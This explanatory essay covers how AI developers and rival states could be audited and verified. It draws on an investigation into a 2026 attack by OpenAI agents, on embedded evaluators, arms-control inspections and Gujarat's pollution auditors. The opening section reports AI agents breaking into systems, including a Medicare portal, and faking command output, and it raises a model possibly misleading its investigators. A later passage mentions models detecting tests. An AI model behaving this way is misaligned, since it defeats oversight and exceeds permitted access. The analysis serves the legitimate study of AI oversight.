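The investigators also checked whether their data was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They could do this check only because OpenAI invited them back. On the first two visits they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, and a sample chosen that way could have misled them.

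Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The records were too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. In at least 7% of the records, an agent had faked the output of a command, though every case they found was a small experiment.

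The investigation's scope excluded some of the most important questions. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, mostly about what the agents did and why. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication or confirm its claims.

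A thorough investigation would need more access. The Decoder reports METR's view that investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI provided much of the access to records and staff, but did not let investigators run every model or search the training data.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

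### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who stay for months can follow a model through training and pursue questions that come up after they sign the contract.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six of them have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but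 it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. METR's November reports on Anthropic came from separate, earlier work, so they don't show how well this arrangement works.

Anthropic's other evaluators are less free to publish or have closer business ties to the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting company, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business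 with the companies they assess.

OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

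These are worthwhile projects by credible organisations, but each has a narrow scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also notes that METR's assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to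 deepen the arrangements.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would have much less access than an ordinary employee. OpenAI can still claim to be meeting the White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify what the evaluator must see.

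Evaluators also depend on employees feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Without frank employees to guide them, evaluators with access to the code may never learn which part to examine.

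## How rival states could check one another

A government can make a company on its territory admit an auditor and fine it for refusing, but no regulator has that power over the United States or China. If the two countries agreed to limit some dangerous kind of AI, each would have to check the other's compliance itself or find an inspector both could accept. An auditor such as METR may be independent of Anthropic, but Chinese officials would still see its staff as Americans.

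Each country could also gain by cheating. If both promised to test their most powerful models for months before using them, a country that secretly skipped the tests would get months ahead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that states may be unwilling to restrain themselves if they can't trust others to do the same. Even a government that would prefer to comply may cheat because it expects the other side to.

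Inspections also carry more risk between states, because a state whose secrets leak may lose a military advantage, while a company loses money. The risk is greater for AI than for most weapons, because an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them, while one who sees a missile can't take it away.

### Detecting cheating without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep arming when both sides would be better off with the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, because states could let each other monitor their arms. With enough monitoring, each side would detect cheating immediately and respond, so neither would have to trust the other.

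Their explanation is that monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to detect cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman express the temptation to cheat mathematically. If we leave out the discount they apply to future gains, a state will comply when

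[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the state loses if its cheating is detected. G is the value to that state of the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 120 and k is 2. The temptation on the right is 0.1 × 120 − 2 = 10. If the rival's spies would detect 30% of attempts, the left side is 0.37 × 20 = 7.4, so the state cheats. If inspections raise detection to 60%, the left side becomes 12.8 and the state complies. But if the inspectors also learn enough to give their own government an advantage in a war, that government may break the deal to use that advantage. The state being inspected can foresee this and refuse the inspections.

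In the model, monitoring never produces a false alarm. This assumption is optimistic for AI, since an odd power reading at a data centre could have an innocent cause.

Between the world wars, the great powers faced this trade-off. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

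### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and included inspections. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, each of which had its own identifying number, and each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so that the inspectors saw how many there were but not their design.

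Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties between Washington and Moscow arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. But inspections lasted only as long as both sides allowed them. Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States could still see missile silos by satellite but couldn't count the warheads inside. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, published by CSBA, describes the treaty's only extension, which ran from February 2021 to February 2026, as unconditional.

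The covers worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, and inspectors could count them without seeing the secret part. An AI agreement would often concern what a model can do, which depends on the weights its developer wants to hide. The nearest equivalent to a cover is the cryptographic fingerprint that auditors could use to identify a tested model.

### Watching from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. A state could use five without the other state's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial records. Three require the other state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two need new rules for hardware, under which chips would report their location or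 any unauthorised use.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. However, electricity use doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering chatbot requests.

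Some of these methods have worked elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to assess what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. A whistleblower in a police state would risk much more than a career, so money might not be enough.

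Wasil and colleagues also describe ways to evade each method. A state could build a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, or put it inside a power plant, where high energy use looks normal. It could buy equipment through shell companies, or avoid customs records by making its own chips. A state would probably have to do several of these things at once, which would cost more and involve more people who might reveal the project.

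### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking the computing that a state declares and making sure that it has no undeclared computing. They limit their proposal to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and describe six largely independent layers of verification. The table follows their summary, though the secrecy column is partly inferred from how each layer works.

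| Layer | What it observes | What it could catch | Cost in secrecy | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of the chips' activity | Work that differs from what the state declared | High if the chip or its maker isn't secure, because the chip handles the model itself | Partly; some features are common, but not secure enough to satisfy a rival |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that differs from what the state declared | High unless both sides have vetted the device and the analysis stays confidential | No; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
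| Analog sensors | Physical signs such as power use | Computing missing from the declared total | Low for power readings, higher when inspectors rerun parts of the work to check it | No; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Any violation, including a hidden data centre | Moderate, since staff could reveal unrelated secrets | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Answers and inconsistencies | Any violation | Moderate, depending on the questions | Yes |
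| National intelligence | Spies' reports, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Any violation | High, and the target can't set limits | Yes |

The chip features, taps and sensors would be the most precise layers, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each of the six layers independently caught half of all violations, together they would catch 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on someone who knows about the violation and will reveal it, so a small, loyal team could defeat both.

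Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near future because they think physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. That is probably true, but relying on inspections makes the trade-off worse, because a state without a trustworthy sensor has to let foreign inspectors into its facilities.

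Better verification technology could also make some origin-based rules unnecessary. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to whole countries, partly because it can't see what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could verify how buyers used the chips, it could allow harmless uses and still prevent military ones. This approach assumes that the rule limits the right thing. Inspectors might prove, for example, that a model stayed below a computing threshold without showing that it was safe.

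### Sampling records and missing data centres

Inspectors can check a random sample of a data centre's records, much as an auditor could with a chatbot's replies. Suppose the data centre keeps a record of each job its chips run, and 5% of the records show a violation. Checking 60 of them finds at least one violation with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of samples needed hardly depends on whether the data centre has ten thousand records or ten million. But the inspectors have to choose the records themselves, and the records have to be genuine. Collecting 60 samples may take a long time. If 5% of a country's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten New START inspections a year, each checking one random missile, would have had a 40% chance of finding one in the first year and would have taken six years, or 60 inspections, to reach 95%.

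The 95% figure holds only if the cheating happens at a declared site. Suppose a state that meant to cheat would use a hidden data centre four times out of five. Checking 60 records from its declared sites would then catch it with probability 0.2 × 0.95, or about 19%. Checking every record would raise this only to 20%. A clean sample shows that the declared sites are probably complying, but gives almost no information about undeclared ones.

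Inspectors could look for missing chips instead, by comparing the number that factories made with the number in known data centres. The count would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors could account for 97% of them, the other 30,000 could finish the training run described above in about 96 days. The count would also have to include chips the country made itself, so inspectors would probably need access to its factories.

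Detection deters cheating only if a response follows. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. In the earlier example, inspections raised the expected penalty for cheating to 12.8, above the temptation of 10. If the other side responded to only three in four violations, the expected penalty would fall to 9.6 and the state would cheat, even with equally effective inspections.

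### Whose standards prevail

States can't check one another until they agree on what counts as a violation, and several bodies write standards that could settle this. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint committee on AI in which each participating country's standards body has one vote. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, and companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also writes technical standards.

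A network of national AI institutes, founded in 2024, compares methods for testing models. Its ten founding members included the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China, which proposed a world AI organisation in 2025. The EU and China have binding rules, while federal standards in the United States are mostly voluntary.

Critics argue that shared standards can serve the interests of those who write them. A rule requiring developers to keep their model weights secret would hardly affect most leading American companies but would end the business model of several Chinese companies that release theirs. A rule requiring publication would do the reverse. Both rules have serious safety arguments behind them, since secrecy makes it harder to remove a model's safeguards and publication makes it easier for outsiders to study the model. Verification has the same problem. If it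 relied on security features in American-designed chips, China would have to trust American hardware.

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. President Xi has called for international cooperation and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes India and Brazil. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) presents Xi's proposal as an alternative to Western systems. Both positions suit the country that holds them, though that isn't enough to show that either is wrong. Global rules could slow the United States, as the leader in AI, and open models would spread Chinese technology.

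Agreement is easier on technical rules that let products work together. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an International Telecommunication Union initiative on AI agents, told Global Times that Chinese and American companies could work with Europeans on protocols for agents from different developers (*What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the idea is plausible because a company gains nothing by secretly using an incompatible protocol, whereas it does gain by secretly skipping a safety test.

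### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

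Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave more detail on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

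A government can warn another about an incident only if it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into the other country's websites would be a likely reason to do so. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal fits that description, but even the strict Illinois law would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. If the portal had been Chinese, the US government might not have known about the breach in order to warn China.

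Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

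This promise would be very hard to verify. Satellite images can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it, and an inspector could find out only by examining command systems, which a military would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. The agreement may still be useful, since neither country wants its own machines to start a war, so both have a reason to comply and less checking is needed.

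Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. So far, the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have announced no way for either to check what the other says.

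### What experts expect by 2035

Most of the foreign-policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey doubted that countries would agree on common rules. Brandt and Segal asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how coherent international AI governance would be by 2035. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and the median was 29. The experts also expected different markets and governments to adopt competing standards for the safety, security and transparency of frontier models.

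CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* asked experts who would most likely have driven binding international rules if such rules emerged. A plurality chose the United States and China, acting through an agreement. An expert who thought such rules almost impossible could still have given that answer, so the result isn't a prediction that the two countries will reach a deal. Brandt and Segal themselves call such a deal "a dim prospect".

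More than 70% of the experts thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In their shorter article, Brandt and Segal restate this as a claim that an accident is the most likely trigger for change, but the experts were asked how much an accident would matter if one happened, not how likely it was. Their view is consistent with *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, which suggests that countries may tolerate more invasive monitoring when they think a technology is more dangerous.

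The survey closed in mid-June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the September announcement, and either could have changed some answers. Most respondents were North American, so their answers are weak evidence of what China would accept.

### Whether trust has to come first

On one view, states need to verify each other's conduct because they distrust each other. If they trusted each other, they could rely on promises. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a state sure to detect cheating doesn't need to know whether its rival means well. The nuclear treaties support this view, since Washington and Moscow agreed to inspections while each could destroy the other.

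Others think that states need some trust before they will accept verification. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that we should ask why adversaries would negotiate an agreement before working out how to enforce it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recommend that Washington and Beijing develop a habit of talking. George Chen, a consultant who attended a business summit in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that in trade, easy deals can build trust for harder ones.

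Iraq shows what can happen without that trust. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the war of 2003. A state that is complying may still refuse a check, which makes it look like a state that is cheating.

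These views partly concern different kinds of trust. Verification can reduce the need to trust that a rival will keep its promise, but each side must still trust inspectors not to misuse what they see. Satellites and other methods that need no permission require the least trust of this second kind. Rivals could therefore start by limiting something they can observe from a distance, such as the number of very large data centres, much as the powers of the 1920s started with battleships. Such a limit would be easier to check than a safety test, but would do less to make the models in those data centres safe.

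## Why checks may not replace trust

Every check relies on something that nobody has checked. Attestation, for example, relies on the company that made the chip. Residual trust is what people must still take on someone's word after using every available check. Critics doubt that residual trust can become so small that a developer's character and country stop mattering.

### Trust in the auditor

Outsiders who rely on an audit have to trust the auditor. They also have to trust the people who wrote the standard to have required the right things, and the makers of the auditor's tools. For instance, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used one of OpenAI's models to read OpenAI's records. A sceptic can object that anyone who checks the auditor would also need to be checked.

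The earlier calculation can show how much an unreliable auditor matters. A ministry stood to gain 10 units from a trustworthy developer and lose 90 from an untrustworthy one. A check that caught 80% of untrustworthy developers lowered the required probability of trustworthiness from 0.9 to about 0.64, but this assumed that the auditor was honest and competent. Suppose the auditor is reliable only half the time and otherwise passes everyone. The check then catches 0.5 × 80% = 40% of untrustworthy developers, and the expected loss from an untrustworthy one is 0.6 × 90 = 54. The ministry should now rely on the developer only if

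p > 54 / (10 + 54) ≈ 0.84

More generally, if r is the chance that the auditor is reliable and d is the share of untrustworthy developers that a reliable auditor catches, the condition is

p > (1 − rd)L / (G + (1 − rd)L)

The best reply to the sceptic is that 0.84 is still lower than 0.9. Even an auditor who fails half the time is worth having, as long as the audit is cheap and the ministry knows how often the auditor fails. Relying on an auditor instead of the developer can also help, because the auditor may have less reason to lie and outsiders can judge it by its record with many clients. An auditor's reliability may depend largely on who hires it, which economists have tested in India.

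### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

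The existing rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off an auditor for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

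Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

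The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

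These results also give a rough catch rate. Under the old system, 44.3% of readings were really over the limit and auditors reported 15.5%, so they disclosed about 35% of violations if they raised no false alarms. Under the new system, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, a catch rate of about 86%. In the ministry's example, p would have to be above 0.85 with a catch rate of 35%, but only above 0.56 with a catch rate of 86%. AI auditors might match neither rate, but the difference shows how much the same kind of audit can improve.

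Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors. The same firm could be more or less trustworthy depending on who chose it, who paid it and whether anyone checked its work.

Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly through cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants under the old system raise this estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

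The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked serious penalties.

### What carries over to AI

The trial is a good reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. The Illinois law bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but developers still choose the auditor. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient.

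Copying only one part of the reform would be risky. Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors could pocket higher pay, or pass some of it back to the plant, if nobody rechecked their work. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. The trial was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. This evidence is weaker, though, because everyone in the new system got the bonus scheme at the same time.

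AI differs from pollution in ways that make the reform harder to copy. A second inspector could repeat an auditor's measurement at the same chimney, so inaccurate readings were fairly easy to identify. But two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model could help to build a weapon. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier model. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't make them very independent if there were only three and they all hoped to work for the same developer.

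An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for audits that require this kind of learning, such as audits of a company's accounts. But an evaluator who spends three years among a developer's staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

Someone also has to run the central fund. A state regulator could do it in Gujarat, but Chinese officials wouldn't regard an auditor as independent merely because the American government had assigned and paid it.

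### Boeing's checks on itself

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor made new software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft in 2017, but had delegated many of the checks to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on the agency's behalf.

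Much of what we know about these employees comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about this test result, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In 2016, one of the representatives raised concerns within Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes.

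The representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Auditors at the Department of Transportation found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were "adequately independent", according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. This finding supports the committee's report, which readers might suspect of partisanship because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it.

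Boeing largely checked itself, which is a good argument for independent auditing. But career FAA officials also gave the committee examples of managers siding with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts. Those experts didn't work for Boeing, and their independence was of little use when their superiors could ignore them.

Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee acknowledged that some failures to pass on information broke no rule. A manufacturer can therefore meet the official requirements and still sell a dangerous product, and so can an AI developer that writes its own safety plan.

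### What a standard leaves out

An auditor normally checks only what the standard covers, and a standard can easily omit a developer's intentions, later changes to its product, or the power the developer gains.

Changes made after a check are the easiest of these problems to deal with. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surfaces further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who approved the removal didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash. An AI developer can change a model's instructions or filters even faster. Making a pass lapse automatically after any such change would address much of this problem.

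Intentions are harder to check, because a developer that means to misuse its position later has good reason to behave well now. The most practical response is to limit what such a developer could do, for instance by encrypting users' data. But encryption does not protect against a developer that plans to use a powerful model against its competitors or critics.

Tests can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. O'Neill gives the example of school league tables, which treat exam grades in different subjects as equivalent and can distort the education they assess. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of their audits, so they could run their pollution controls on those days. AI developers could similarly train a model to do well on a known set of questions. Unannounced tests with new questions would help, though some models may detect that they are being tested.

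Safety standards may be least effective at limiting a developer's growing power. Each time a developer passes a test, more governments and companies may come to depend on it, until none of them can easily refuse its terms. This could happen even if all of its products were safe. Competition law and limits on ownership might restrain such a company, but lawmakers would have to decide how much private power to accept, which test results cannot settle.

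### When audits produce paperwork

O'Neill has long worried that systems of accountability can do harm. Her 2002 Reith Lectures asked whether complex accountability systems themselves damage trust, according to a publisher's note reproduced in Diversity Reading List's *O'Neill, Onora. A Question of Trust*. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls more than its work. The organisation then learns to keep good records of those controls, and the audit reassures people, though they learn little from it about how well the organisation does its job.

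In her later lecture on auditors, O'Neill says that accountability should give professionals a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence for deciding whom to trust. Medical consent forms often fail to provide that evidence. Patients sign documents they can't understand, which protects doctors from liability, but a simpler, honest explanation might earn more trust. An AI company that published a 300-page safety report could fail in the same way, even if every sentence in it were true.

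O'Neill also notes that polls generally show trust declining over the two or three decades in which accountability grew, and suggests that more accountability may be the wrong remedy. This is weak evidence that audits reduce trust. Trust might have fallen because better audits exposed more misconduct, and many other things changed in those decades. O'Neill accepts that malpractice and incompetence explain some of the decline.

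False assurance can do more harm than having no audit. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer is trustworthy. Without an audit it would decline, because 70% is below the 90% it requires. If it hires an auditor it believes is fully reliable, it expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 18 = 1.6 units, so it accepts any developer that passes. But if the auditor is reliable only half the time, the expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 54 = −9.2 units, and the ministry would have done better to decline without an audit. Ordinary users could make the same mistake, since British participants trusted an AI system more when it had a certificate from an unnamed foundation.

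The old audits in Gujarat fit this criticism well. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to end the audits, arguing in part that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

But the best reply also comes from Gujarat, where changing the auditors' incentives made similar reports much more accurate within two years. Auditing therefore doesn't have to produce empty paperwork. O'Neill, too, wants "more intelligent accountability" rather than the abolition of audits. It would give non-experts evidence they can understand, though in the lecture she leaves the details to each field.

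### The right to decide

Even if an AI developer passes every test, its auditors are independent, and the public can understand their reports, people might still object to the developer deciding how much risk everyone else must bear. An auditor might establish that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Whether that chance is low enough, and whether the benefits justify it, are political questions. The people who could die in the catastrophe have a reasonable claim to a say in answering them, and most of those people may live in countries with no authority over the developer.

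A defender of checks could answer that aircraft and drug manufacturers also impose risks on the public, and most people accept those risks because governments set limits. On this view, the objection is to weak or missing laws, and checks help enforce whatever laws a country adopts. This answer works reasonably well inside a democracy, but less well for a foreigner who can't vote for the legislature that sets the limits.

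Another reply draws on O'Neill, who argues that the aim is to place trust well, by trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the untrustworthy. A check that leads people to reject an untrustworthy developer has therefore succeeded, even though it reduced trust. She also thinks we seldom need to judge a whole institution, because we can usually judge a particular claim or commitment. For example, someone could accept an auditor's finding that a model protects users' data but deny that its developer should have any special influence over military policy.

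People who still reject a developer after good test results aren't necessarily being irrational. Neither test results nor audits can give a developer the right to decide. That authority has to come from a process that the affected people accept, such as legislation or a treaty.

### Replacement, supplement or institutions first

Checks can most plausibly replace trust when the claims being checked are narrow. If a check caught every untrustworthy developer in time, d and r would both be 1, and the formula would require only that p be above zero. American and Russian inspectors came fairly close to this when they counted warheads on missiles, since neither side had to believe that the other meant well. But to replace trust in a developer altogether, checks would have to catch nearly all serious misconduct, including kinds that nobody yet knows how to measure.

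Others think that checks can only *supplement* trust. This view fits the formula whenever d is between 0 and 1, and it fits Gujarat, where the new system reduced false reports but did not end them. But the view is vague, because a company could call even a very superficial audit a useful supplement. Its defenders should specify what the check covers, how often it fails and whom people still have to trust.

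A third group holds that *accountable institutions must come first*, since an audit does little if nobody acts on it. The FAA's experts were overruled, which supports this view. So does the Gujarat trial, because the regulator there already had a record of punishing polluters. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants in the study that submitted audits. A new AI regulator with small fines and few staff might get equally honest reports but change companies' behaviour much less.

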